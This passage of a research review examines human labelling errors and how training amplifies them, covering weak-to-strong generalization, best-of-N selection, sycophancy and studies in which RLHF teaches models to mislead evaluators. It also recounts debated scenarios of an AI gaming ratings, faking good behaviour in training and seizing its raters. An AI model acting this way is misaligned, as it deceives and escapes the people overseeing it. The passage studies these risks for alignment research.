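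The two datasets also show that η(x) depends on the raters as well as on the case. Both use photographs from the same source and the same ten classes, but the single-label error rate is about 5% in CIFAR-10H and 18% in CIFAR-10N. For ten images, Peterson and colleagues paid CIFAR-10H raters about 7.5 cents and did not rush them, while CIFAR-10N raters received three cents plus a possible bonus. Wei and colleagues argue that the conditions used for CIFAR-10H make it less representative of ordinary labelling work. Developers can't assume that error rates measured under one set of conditions will hold for raters hired under another.

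### Errors in the trusted answers

A measured error can also result from a problem with the trusted label. The original CIFAR images came from web searches, and students then checked whether each image matched its search term. The correct label therefore rests partly on information that later raters never saw, and a very blurred photograph may not show enough to recover it. Some CIFAR-100 images also contain more than one of the 100 classes. When a man holds up a flatfish, the official label is "flatfish", but workers tend to answer "man", which is counted as an error even though the picture does show a man.

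Datasets chosen for their difficulty can contain many wrong reference labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a set that image classifiers tend to get wrong, are mislabeled. Selecting cases that look hard also selects mislabeled ones, so raters can appear worse on hard cases than they are.

The person who checked labels for that study also made mistakes. On 29 test images whose correct labels were known, the checker accepted 29% of the wrong labels but never rejected a correct one. The researchers therefore divide the observed share of wrong labels by 0.71, the fraction of wrong labels that the checker catches, which raises the estimate for ImageNet-Hard from 36% to 44%. Like other corrections for class-conditional noise, this one assumes that the checker misses wrong labels at a uniform rate, so it will be too small if the collection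 has many subtle mistakes that are easier to miss.

### What human errors cost in training

Wei and colleagues compared human label noise with the same amount of artificial noise. The artificial labels match the average rates at which humans confuse each class with the others, so trucks are labelled as automobiles as often as in the human data, but the mislabelled trucks are chosen at random. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled test images for networks trained on one label per image, averaged over the three sets of labels in CIFAR-10N.

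| Training method | Correct labels | Artificial noise | Human noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.9% | 91.0% | 85.5% |
| Forward correction | 93.0% | 91.3% | 86.7% |
| ELR | 93.5% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| DivideMix | 95.4% | 95.5% | 95.2% |

With ordinary training, artificial noise lowers accuracy by about 2 percentage points and human noise by more than 7. The gap is 4.5 to 6 points, depending on the set of labels. Wei and colleagues attribute it to people mislabelling misleading images, because a network more easily memorises a wrong label that suits the picture. A random wrong label, such as "truck" on a clear photograph of hatchbacks, conflicts with what the network has learned from similar images.

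Forward correction estimates how often each class is mislabelled as each other class and adjusts the training loss accordingly. It assumes class-conditional noise and recovers only about 1 of the 7 points. The last two methods rely on what the network learns before it starts to memorise mistakes. ELR pushes the network's predictions to stay close to its early ones, while DivideMix discards labels that the network fits poorly and keeps training on those images without labels. DivideMix's results differ by less than half a point between human and artificial noise, and ELR does slightly better with human noise.

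DivideMix reaches 95.2% accuracy on new images even though 17.7% of its training labels are wrong. A vote among three workers is right on 91% of the training images, so pooling evidence from many similar images can help more than collecting two extra labels for each one. This is good evidence that most human errors in CIFAR-10N are surrounded by correct labels on similar images. The same method would have no basis for detecting the errors if most raters mislabeled a whole group of similar images.

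On CIFAR-100N, human noise lowers the accuracy of ordinary training by only 1.2 points more than artificial noise does. But the artificial labels match the human labels' average confusions for each class, including classes whose most common label is wrong. Since both sets of labels contain those mistakes, comparing them doesn't measure how much harm the mistakes do. DivideMix reaches 71.1% accuracy on this dataset with human labels and 76.9% with correct ones.

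Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, show that such methods can fail when errors take a different form. They label images with classifiers rather than people. They blur an image or add frost, static or some other disturbance, then use the answer of one of four classifiers, picked at random, as the label. At comparable error rates, the resulting spread of answers matches the human votes in CIFAR-10H more closely than the spread from an earlier benchmark, which used imperfect classifiers to label undisturbed images. Mild disturbances such as light frost or fog give the closest match.

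Severe disturbances push many different images towards the same wrong label. With strong static, about 49% of the labels are wrong, and the classifiers use "frog" so often that only 24% of the images with that label show one. DivideMix reaches 46% accuracy on these labels, compared with 58% on the earlier benchmark at a similar error rate, while ordinary training falls only from 63% to 61%. DivideMix relies on wrong labels being hard to fit, and many of these are easy to fit. The severe settings are far from the human votes in CIFAR-10H, so these results are better evidence of a weakness in the methods than of how people make errors.

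### Disagreement between raters of language models

Researchers seldom have a trusted answer to check ratings of language models against, so they study how raters disagree. Disagreement is a poor measure of error even for images. Peterson and colleagues trained image classifiers on the full spread of votes in CIFAR-10H, so that an image might count as 80% cat and 20% dog. These classifiers were 1 percentage point more accurate on other CIFAR-10 images than those trained on the single correct label, and 2 points more accurate on a set of less familiar images. The minority votes were wrong as labels, but they contained useful information about which things look alike.

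When annotators disagree about which response they prefer, the minority may not be wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, analysed two datasets in which several people compared the same pairs of responses. MultiPref has four annotators for each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of about 12,000. Leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference, annotators favoured different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

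To find out why, the researchers read samples of these pairs and listed ten causes in four classes: unclear tasks, style, refusals and errors. Three of them then labeled 50 further pairs from each dataset, often assigning more than one cause to a pair.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
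| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53, and people reasonably differ over which they prefer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of the disagreements. For these pairs, η(x) has no value until the developer decides whose taste or which reading of the prompt counts as right. Zhang and colleagues also found that standard reward models score one response above the other about as decisively when annotators disagree as when they agree.

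Errors in a response appear in only 14% and 24% of the disagreements, but these figures probably understate how often errors mislead raters. Zhang and colleagues could list an error as a cause only if they noticed it, and they acknowledge that errors can be hard to detect. More importantly, they sampled only pairs on which annotators disagreed. If every annotator misses an error, they may all prefer the flawed response, and the pair is then left out of the sample.

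### Inconsistent raters and harm judgments

Some disagreement comes from unreliable answers, and it may not average out. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of pairs. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

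To see whether this affects collective verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each rater an inconsistency score, which compares how much the rater's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. They then repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. They also report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of majority verdicts, but they don't show how that figure follows from these counts.

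If inconsistency were random noise around a shared opinion, both halves should have had about the same average. They did not, so Ghafouri and colleagues describe the errors as biased towards permissiveness. Two other explanations are possible. A rater who answers at random on a scale with fixed ends averages about 50, which is too low for very harmful prompts, so carelessness can look like permissiveness. Prompts on the same theme can also differ in how harmful they are, so a rater who distinguishes carefully between them may get a higher inconsistency score than one who calls them all dangerous.

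Without a trusted answer, we cannot tell whether removing the inconsistent raters corrected the verdicts it changed or made them wrong. The experiment does show that the choice of raters can change a noticeable share of verdicts when panels are small. Screening raters in advance would not help much, because age, education, politics and the other traits Ghafouri and colleagues examined explained almost none of the inconsistency.

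### Mistakes that every rater makes

CIFAR-10N provides a rare count of errors that checking for disagreement between raters would miss. All three workers chose the same label on 60.27% of images, but that label was correct on only 59.79% of images. They chose the same wrong label on the other 0.48%, or about 240 images. Independent errors at a uniform rate of 17.7% would produce only three or four such images if wrong votes were spread evenly over the other nine classes. They could produce about 275 if all wrong votes on an image went to the same class, so the count is consistent with workers tending to make the same mistakes.

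Agreement is still a useful sign in this dataset. The vote is wrong on 0.8% of the unanimous images and about 22% of the others, so a developer with money for extra checks would do well to spend most of it where workers disagree. But those checks would miss the 240 images where the unanimous vote is wrong, which look as reliable as the roughly 30,000 that all three workers got right. Wei and colleagues could find them only because the images already had labels from another source.

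Ghafouri and colleagues point out that checking consistency by asking the same person again also can't detect annotators who always read a criterion differently from the developer. If most annotators share that reading, they will also agree with one another.

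## Experiments that keep the error rate fixed and change the pattern

People's mistakes cluster in certain cases, and different people often make the same ones. The harm depends on what a system learns from the labels. Researchers can test this by introducing errors into the same share of labels in different patterns, training a model on each set and comparing the results.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the model that best predicts their answers also predicts their mistakes. Such a model would predict high ratings on exactly the cases that fool people. In World C, for example, a rule that copied the majority's mistakes fitted the labels better than the true rule. Yudkowsky adds that a system that perfectly maximised those ratings would kill the raters. Experiments with fixed sets of labels can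 test whether a trained model learns the errors, but not this further claim.

In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist, Simplicia, gives a common reply to the argument about systematic errors. She finds the argument plausible as philosophy, but points out that neural networks can learn well from extremely noisy labels. She asks why biased human ratings should cause a catastrophe rather than a small loss of performance.

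### Networks that learn from mostly wrong labels

Simplicia's evidence comes from image classification. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues took a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added more and more copies with random labels. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a small network still recognised 91% of new images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With ten random labels per correct one, a larger network reached 85% on CIFAR-10.

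Some of the random labels are right by chance. If an image of a 7 has one correct label and 100 random ones, about 11 of the 101 labels are 7, and each of the other digits gets about 10. The error rate is 89%, but the correct digit is still the most common label. It leads each wrong digit by about 11 to 10, which corresponds to an error rate of just under 48% in a two-way choice.

A network needs much more data when the correct label has only a small lead over the wrong ones. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty. Including the random labels, the total rose from 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of 23. The right digit's lead over each wrong digit shrank from 1/11 of the labels to 1/51, and for that change the inverse-square rule for random noise predicts a factor of about 21.

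Rolnick and colleagues attribute the result to the way training averages over a batch of examples. Each label pushes the network's weights in some direction. Pushes from random labels mostly cancel out, while those from correct labels add up. To test this, the researchers simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the random labels with their average effect. Accuracy then did not change as the noise increased.

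Rolnick and colleagues also tried noise that favours particular wrong answers. With 20 noisy labels for every correct one, they made one wrong digit steadily more common until it appeared as often as the right one. In one version, this was the digit that networks most often confuse with the right one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the two digits were almost equally common. These results therefore depend on the correct label remaining the most common, and the experiment did not test cases where a wrong label outnumbers it.

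The noise was also class-conditional, so an unusual 7 was no more likely to be mislabelled than an ordinary one, whereas in the human labels for CIFAR-10, unusual images were mislabelled more often. Rolnick and colleagues state that they studied only non-adversarial noise.

### Learning from a weaker model's mistakes

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI later studied errors that depend on the case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used a small language model as the rater and a large one as the student. The small model stands in for people who supervise an AI system more capable than they are. The researchers trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained the student on those labels. They knew the correct answers, so they could check the student's answers against them.

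Their main measure is the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy).

In one test, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%. A newer network reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's. With AlexNet's labels, it therefore recovered 7.6 points, or about 42%, of the 18.3-point gap between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy when trained on correct labels.

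AlexNet always gives the same answer for the same picture, so its errors are persistent, and no algorithm could identify them from the labels alone. But the student had already learned from unlabelled pictures which ones look alike, and this probably made some of AlexNet's answers look out of place among those for similar pictures. Large language models get similar help from pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. When GPT-4 learned from the smallest supervisor, it recovered about a quarter of the gap on the median language task. Recovery was particularly poor when the labels were preferences between ChatGPT responses.

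To see how much the type of mistake matters, Burns and colleagues made six sets of labels with the same accuracy for each task.

| Which labels are wrong | What it represents |
|---|---|
| Those the weak model gets wrong | Limited ability |
| A random selection | Pure noise |
| Those on the longest prompts | A bias that is easy to learn |
| Those on the shortest prompts | Another bias based on length |
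| Those where a strong model trained on correct labels is least sure | Errors on hard cases |
| Those where that model is most confidently right | Errors on clear cases |

Only the random selection resembles random noise. In the other sets, the error rate is 100% for some recognisable kind of case.

Results varied widely even though every set had the same share of wrong labels. With random flips, accuracy often improved throughout training because the student learned the correct pattern and ignored the noise. With errors on the longest prompts, the student soon began to copy them. With errors from an actual weak model, the student often improved at first and then started copying them.

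A simpler experiment shows the difference more clearly. The researchers used a language model to turn science questions into lists of numbers, and trained linear rules to judge the answers. The weak supervisor used only the first part of each list. The student used the whole list, so it could reproduce the supervisor's rule exactly. The student was little more accurate than its supervisor. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's mistakes with an equal number of random label flips, the student became much more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

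They then combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor that saw 300 numbers. The student filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so its accuracy came close to the supervisor's before the flips.

Finally, the researchers made the weak model's mistakes very easy to copy by adding a sentence to every prompt that gave the weak model's verdict and asked for the student's opinion. The labels, including the wrong ones, stayed the same, but the average gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. This is good evidence that the harm from an error depends on how easily the student can reproduce it, as well as how often it occurs.

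### How far students can resist copying

Larger students copied fewer of the weak model's mistakes, even without early stopping, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least when data is limited. This result is encouraging, but it may not extend to human errors. Pretraining on human writing gives a model extensive training in predicting what people say, but does not teach it to imitate small language models. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may copy human errors more easily, and that their own results may therefore be too optimistic.

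Longer training can also make the student copy more of the supervisor's errors. With unlimited data, a student trained only to fit the weak labels should imitate the supervisor perfectly. In practice, when the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment raised the share of the gap recovered on language tasks by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. But finding that moment required the correct answers, which a developer who relies on weak supervision doesn't have.

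Burns and colleagues had more success with a confidence loss, which mixes the weak label with the student's own current verdict. Suppose the supervisor gives the right answer a probability of 30%, but the student already favours it. If both count equally, the student trains towards a probability of

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 65%.

If the student predicts the wrong answer, the target for the right one falls to 15%. The method therefore strengthens whatever the student already predicts, which helps when pretraining has made that prediction correct. On language tasks with the largest gap between models, the method raised the median recovery from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. When the prompt contained the weak model's answer, average recovery was only 0.046 even with the confidence loss. A loss designed to tolerate noisy labels did no better than ordinary training.

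EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, later tested the confidence loss and two other modified losses in a write-up called *weak to strong*. None of the three was convincingly better than the ordinary loss.

Removing wrong labels can also harm training. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* reports that strong students overfit to a weak supervisor's errors, but that simply filtering out these errors can lower the quality of the remaining questions and leave the student weak on hard ones. Burns and colleagues found a similar problem in chess. When they trained models only on correct solutions to easy puzzles, the models' performance on very hard puzzles stayed the same or got slightly worse. Developers who discard hard cases because people often mislabel them may therefore lose examples that the model needs.

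### Errors that depend on a robot's behaviour

In the experiments described so far, a model classifies something. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tests how wrong labels affect a system that acts on what it has learned. A simulated robot learns to walk or run from comparisons between short clips of its movement, the same method used in RLHF. A program labels the comparisons using the true scores, so the researchers can make exactly 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels wrong.

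The experiments compare random errors with several kinds that depend on the clips. Some fall on pairs of clips with similar movements, measured directly or through a network that summarises each clip. Others depend on differences in the force at the robot's joints, or fall on the pairs where the reward model is least certain. Hybrids combine uncertainty with one of the other features. An adversarial version targets RIME, a leading method for detecting wrong comparisons, by choosing errors it is likely to accept.

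The table gives average final scores for two of the three simulated robots, all trained with RIME. Higher scores are better.

| Which comparisons are wrong | HalfCheetah, 10% wrong | HalfCheetah, 40% wrong | Walker, 10% wrong | Walker, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 652 | 309 | 848 | 120 |
| Pairs with similar movements | 585 | 270 | 777 | 360 |
| Pairs that differ in joint force | 642 | 114 | 905 | 271 |
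| Pairs where the model is uncertain | 550 | 2 | 918 | 113 |
| Similar and uncertain pairs | 562 | 0 | 762 | 170 |

The effect of the pattern depends on the robot. Eight patterns at four error rates give 32 comparisons per robot. Patterned errors gave a lower average score than random ones in 30 of these on HalfCheetah, 24 on a four-legged robot called Quadruped, and only 11 on Walker. Each average comes from five runs, and scores often varied by 100 points or more between runs. Many of the smaller differences may therefore be due to chance, but the collapse on HalfCheetah at a 40% error rate is too large for that.

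Errors on similar movements were often fairly harmless. On Walker at the 40% error rate, the robot scored three times as high with these errors as with random ones. Li and colleagues suggest that similar clips tend to have similar rewards, so ranking them wrongly does little damage. This fits the earlier calculation that errors on near ties do little harm. Errors on uncertain pairs can do more harm because a half-trained reward model may score two clips almost equally when one is actually much better. The wrong labels then fall on the pairs where correct labels would improve the model most.

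RIME looks for labels that differ strongly from the reward model's predictions. If the model gives one clip a 95% chance of being better, the natural measure of disagreement is −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05 for a label that favours that clip and −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0 for one that favours the other, so a wrong label is easy to spot. If the model gives the first clip only a 52% chance, the figures are 0.65 and 0.73, and the wrong label looks almost as plausible as the right one.

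Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that don't try to detect errors. RIME came first in 6% of cases on HalfCheetah, 37% on Walker and 44% on Quadruped, whereas a method chosen at random from the four would come first 25% of the time. Denoising therefore seems to have helped on Walker and Quadruped and hurt on HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah, RIME could even do worse than all three other methods when errors fell on similar, uncertain pairs at rates of 30% and 40%. So a developer can't assume that a method shown to work on random errors will improve training on patterned ones.

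In a separate test, a vision-language model judged pictures of the robot's behaviour. The smallest version of Qwen 2.5 VL was wrong on 45.8% of comparisons in CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole. Training still worked fairly well, reaching a final score of −201, compared with −2,237 when errors were random at the same rate (scores closer to zero are better). Most of the vision-language model's mistakes were on similar images, and the reward model still learned which behaviour was clearly good or bad.

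The middle-sized version was wrong on only 7% of comparisons, but its score was −158, compared with −22 for random errors. The researchers ran the larger models only once each, so this reversal may be due to chance. All the models failed on a harder task, robot soccer, where the ball was sometimes almost hidden behind the goal. Here the model could miss a detail that was crucial to the right answer, which is more like overlooking a hidden flaw than misjudging a near tie.

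### Why a student inherits some errors and filters out others

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a mathematical account of this filtering for a simple class of students. Their main case is a linear student that finds the closest match to the supervisor's labels among the rules it can represent. The supervisor's error then splits into a part that the student can represent, which it inherits in full, and a part that it cannot represent, which it filters out. Measured by average squared error against the truth,

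supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part,

student's error = inherited part + A,

where A is the error the student would have with correct labels, because it may be unable to represent the true rule exactly. The student beats its supervisor if the filtered part is larger than A.

Li and Cai describe two situations in which the supervisor's average squared error is 5 in both, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Suppose the supervisor's error has one component of 4 and another of 1, and A is 2. A student that can represent only the small component has an error of 1 + 2 = 3, while one that can represent only the large component has an error of 4 + 2 = 6, which is worse than the supervisor's.

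The most accurate supervisor may therefore not be the best teacher. A student that filters out all of one supervisor's large error is left with an error of only A, while a student that inherits a more accurate supervisor's error of 1 is left with A + 1. Li and Cai prove that deciding how much to trust each supervisor based on the supervisors' own errors can be arbitrarily worse than the best choice, measured by the student's error above A.

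The prompt experiment by Burns and colleagues fits this account. Once the weak verdict appears in the prompt, the student can represent the supervisor's whole error by repeating the verdict, so it has nothing to filter out. It is harder to explain why larger students copied fewer mistakes, since they can presumably represent more. A likely reason is that a short training run doesn't teach a student every rule it could represent. Pretraining may let a large model learn the true rule quickly but a small model's odd mistakes only slowly. Li and Cai's more general results cover some training methods that stop early, but only for linear students, so they don't apply to ordinary fine-tuning of a neural network.

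Even with unlimited unlabelled data, a developer could not tell which errors the student will inherit. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the cases, the supervisors' answers and the trained students are identical, but the truth differs. A student that learns from a certain supervisor has a squared error 1 higher than the supervisor's in the first world and 3 lower in the second. As with world C and its mirror image, only trusted labels can distinguish the two. The number of trusted labels needed to choose between supervisors depends on how many differences between the resulting students remain unresolved, which is at most one fewer than the number of supervisors. The number of labels needed does not grow with the size of the student's representation.

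### The exchange between Turner and Wentworth

Alignment researchers Alex Turner and John Wentworth used the Rolnick and Burns experiments to argue about Yudkowsky's claim in an online discussion of the dialogue. Turner took both sets of experiments as evidence against the claim, because networks had learned well even when wrong labels were biased towards confusing classes, and stronger students had kept improving under the same weak supervisor. Turner concluded that learning the raters' errors does not obviously lead to disaster.

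Wentworth replied that Rolnick and colleagues had always kept the correct label at least as common as any other. When the most common wrong digit became as common as the right one, accuracy fell from near 90% to about 50%, by Wentworth's reading of their graph. This would be expected if the network learns how often each label occurs and then gives the most common one. If the wrong digit became more common still, accuracy should fall almost to zero. Yudkowsky's claim concerns cases where people usually give the wrong answer, and the same network would learn to give that wrong answer too.

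Wentworth also pointed out that the test counts only the network's top answer. If a fifth of the images of 1 are labeled 7, a well-trained network should give 7 a probability of about 20% on images of 1. Its top answer is still right, but if it sampled answers from its probabilities, it would answer 7 a fifth of the time. A reward model has a similar problem because developers use the size of its scores as well as their order. As the Bradley–Terry calculation showed, raters who miss a flaw only 30% of the time can make the model badly underestimate how much the flaw matters.

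Turner answered that errors which occur often, but less than half the time, also follow a simple, predictable pattern. If predictable errors were the problem, accuracy should have dropped noticeably as they became more frequent, but it had hardly changed. This is a fair objection to a broad reading of Yudkowsky's claim, that any regular error does serious harm. It does not affect the narrower claim about cases where most raters are wrong.

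Turner also argued that Wentworth's explanation predicted the wrong accuracy curve. If only the most common label matters, accuracy should stay flat for as long as the correct label leads. In ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the correct label is still about 200 times as common as any particular wrong one when there are five random labels for every correct one. But when Rolnick and colleagues added noise to ImageNet, accuracy fell long before the correct label lost its lead. Even top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the network's five best guesses, fell.

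Limited data can explain this. Each photograph appears about six times, once with its correct label and about five times with random ones. With 1,000 classes, all six labels will usually be different, so no label is the most common. The network can identify the correct one only by combining evidence from many similar photographs, which it does imperfectly. Rolnick and colleagues found that networks reach similar accuracy at different noise levels if they have enough data, and the decline disappeared when they simulated an infinite batch on MNIST. The early fall is therefore a result of learning from a finite sample, and Wentworth's explanation still describes what networks eventually learn with plenty of data.

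Wentworth and Turner also disagreed about the weak-to-strong results. Wentworth used the graphs for language tasks to estimate roughly where a student's errors come from when the weak model is right 60% of the time. The student errs on about 10% of the cases the weak model gets right, which adds 6 percentage points of error. It also repeats about 70% of the weak model's mistakes, which adds another 28. Copied mistakes would then account for 28 of the student's 34 points of error, and Wentworth called them the main obstacle to better performance. Turner replied that larger students repeat a smaller share of the weak model's mistakes.

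Another participant objected that the student can repeat a mistake without having copied it. Some questions are hard for both models, and the student might get them wrong even after training on correct labels. For one group of language tasks, Burns and colleagues report an average accuracy of 82% after training on correct labels. If that accuracy applied here, the student would still be wrong on 18% of cases, and the weak labels would account for a net 16 of the 34 points. That is a large effect, but little more than half of Wentworth's figure.

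Wentworth is right that the Rolnick experiments provide almost no evidence about regions where most labels are wrong, because they never create one. Burns and colleagues do, and their results support parts of both positions. When wrong labels follow a pattern that is easy to learn, such as prompt length, student models learn it even though it is false. When the errors come from a small model's lack of ability, a strong student can ignore many of them, and larger students ignore more. Yudkowsky's premise that raters make predictable errors therefore doesn't by itself show that a trained model will learn those errors. That also depends on whether the errors are easier for the model to learn than the truth.

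None of these experiments trained a strong model on human mistakes, so the question is still open for human errors. Pretraining on human writing could make both the truth and common misconceptions easier to learn. Burns and colleagues suggest testing this directly by having children at a third-grade level supervise the strongest available models. Researchers would know the correct answers, and the errors would come from people instead of a small language model.

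## Studies of raters judging outputs optimised for approval

In practice, a system trained for approval changes the answers that raters see, which experiments with fixed labels leave out. Even if the raters are honest and as careful as before, training favours whatever they rate highly, including bad answers that they overrate. Training can therefore find their mistakes as effectively as an adversary would, although nobody intends it to.

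### How selection finds the raters' mistakes

The simplest way to optimise for approval is best-of-N sampling. A model writes N candidate answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest rating. Suppose 1% of candidates are bad, but raters miss the flaw and score these answers above all the others. The developer then keeps a bad answer whenever the candidates include one, which happens with probability

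1 − 0.99^N.

Raters who misjudge 1% of the model's ordinary answers misjudge 10% of the answers selected from batches of 10, 63% of those selected from batches of 100 and 99% of those selected from batches of 500. The error rate rises with batch size even though the raters have not become any worse.

Selection works much better when errors are random. Suppose raters give the wrong verdict on 8% of all answers, good or bad, and the developer keeps only the answers they approve. Bad answers then make up

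(0.01 × 0.08) / (0.01 × 0.08 + 0.99 × 0.92) ≈ 0.09%

of those kept, less than a tenth of their original share.

The 63% also depends on the bad answers being at the very top of the ratings. If they are spread evenly across the top half, the best of 100 is bad only 2% of the time, and adding more candidates never raises that figure. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a formula that covers both cases. If U is the share of the model's ordinary answers rated no higher than a given answer, picking the best of N increases the rate of bad answers by N times the covariance between an answer being bad and U^(N−1). With 100 candidates, U^99 is about 0.91 for an answer at the 99.9th percentile but only 0.00003 for one at the 90th, so answers below the top few percent have almost no effect.

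Training on the ratings has a similar effect. The usual RLHF objective includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β grows as the penalty weakens, then rescales the results to add up to one. If bad answers start with a 1% share and earn g more reward than good ones, their share rises to 2.7% when βg is 1, 50% when it is 4.6 and 97% when it is 8.

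A test with weak optimisation may not predict the effects of stronger optimisation. Shapira and colleagues show that only the average rewards of good and bad answers matter when optimisation is weak (small β), whereas the highest rewards matter most when it is strong (large β). Bad answers that usually score poorly but occasionally score extremely well could therefore become rarer at first and then more common as optimisation gets stronger.

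Their main application is sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a false belief that a user states or implies. If raters prefer agreement, the reward model can learn to score it higher, and training then amplifies it. In their experiments, rewards were often higher for agreement, and this predicted which way the models' behaviour drifted. The amplification is smallest on prompts where the original model almost never agrees with the false belief, because there are few such answers to select during training.

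### A little value or a great deal

The loss from selecting a misrated output depends on how far its rating is from its true value. In the online dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (Tyre and Wentworth, 2023), Eli Tyre accepts Yudkowsky's premise that raters make predictable errors, but asks why a reward that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic, when it might only lose some value where it is wrong.

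Tyre distinguishes fixed ratings from ratings that feed back into the system. With fixed ratings, people score a set of outcomes once, and nothing the system does affects what they see. With feedback, people rate the system's own outputs. Training then discourages the misrepresentations they catch and reinforces the ones they miss, so accidental misrepresentation can develop into sophisticated deception. Tyre concludes that fixed ratings only postpone this problem, after first suggesting that they would avoid it. A reward model trained on fixed ratings will later score the system's outputs, and the system can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

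Wentworth agrees that feedback creates a serious problem but considers it separate from Yudkowsky's claim. Wentworth thinks the word "bias" wrongly suggests that the ratings are nearly right. Ratings that are approximately right everywhere are harmless, but human ratings are sometimes very far from what people want.

Bounded and adversarial noise differ in much the same way as a limit on every rating error differs from a limit on the average error. If a rating never differs from an answer's true value by more than 1 point, the top-rated answer can be at most 2 points worse than the best one, however many answers the system searches. If only the average difference is 1 point, no such limit exists. One answer in 1,000 could be overrated by 1,000 points, and a thorough search would find it.

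Everyday examples show both sides of the disagreement. Tyre once aimed to read more pages per day and ended up reading lighter books, which defeated much of the goal's purpose but was not a disaster. Wentworth describes a day at a theme park where queues take up 95% of the time but only about 30% of the memory, so a rating given afterwards is a poor measure of how most of the day felt. Wentworth expects mild optimisation of such ratings to produce something like the modern economy, which makes people visibly well off but often not very happy. Wentworth expects extinction only from much stronger optimisation.

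Tyre suggests that a trillion examples of happy situations might define happiness well enough for an AI system to pursue it safely. Wentworth replies that a system could understand happiness and still pursue high ratings, because pursuing ratings earns more reward whenever the two differ in training. Once released, a powerful system might stage scenes for the cameras that raters watch, or lock the raters into suits that make them press the approval button. Tyre objects that training would punish such behaviour, and that simple lessons learned early, such as not hurting people, might survive. Wentworth answers that a system that accurately modelled its training could behave well in simulations, where the real raters would mark down bad behaviour, and then seize those raters when it got the chance.

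By the end, Tyre considers the argument a good guess about very capable systems but expects surprises. Both agree that the problem would largely disappear if raters knew everything. A commenter on the dialogue adds that even unlimited selection need not destroy all value. If a rating is the true value plus an independent error, and extreme values are more common than extreme errors, the highest-rated outcomes will be very good. Another commenter doubts that real errors are independent of true value. The same issue arose in the best-of-N example, where the result depended on how many of the very highest ratings were mistakes.

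Human studies can test whether optimisation finds outputs that raters badly misjudge, which is an early step in Wentworth's argument, but not what a far more powerful system would do with real control over its raters.

### Raters misled after training

In the best-known human study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to earn approval and compared people's judgments of outputs from before and after training. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and could run their own tests. Correct judgments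 earned higher pay.

Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. This imitated the students, who mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. Each comparison used 250 questions or programming problems.

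| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after training | Wrong outputs approved, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

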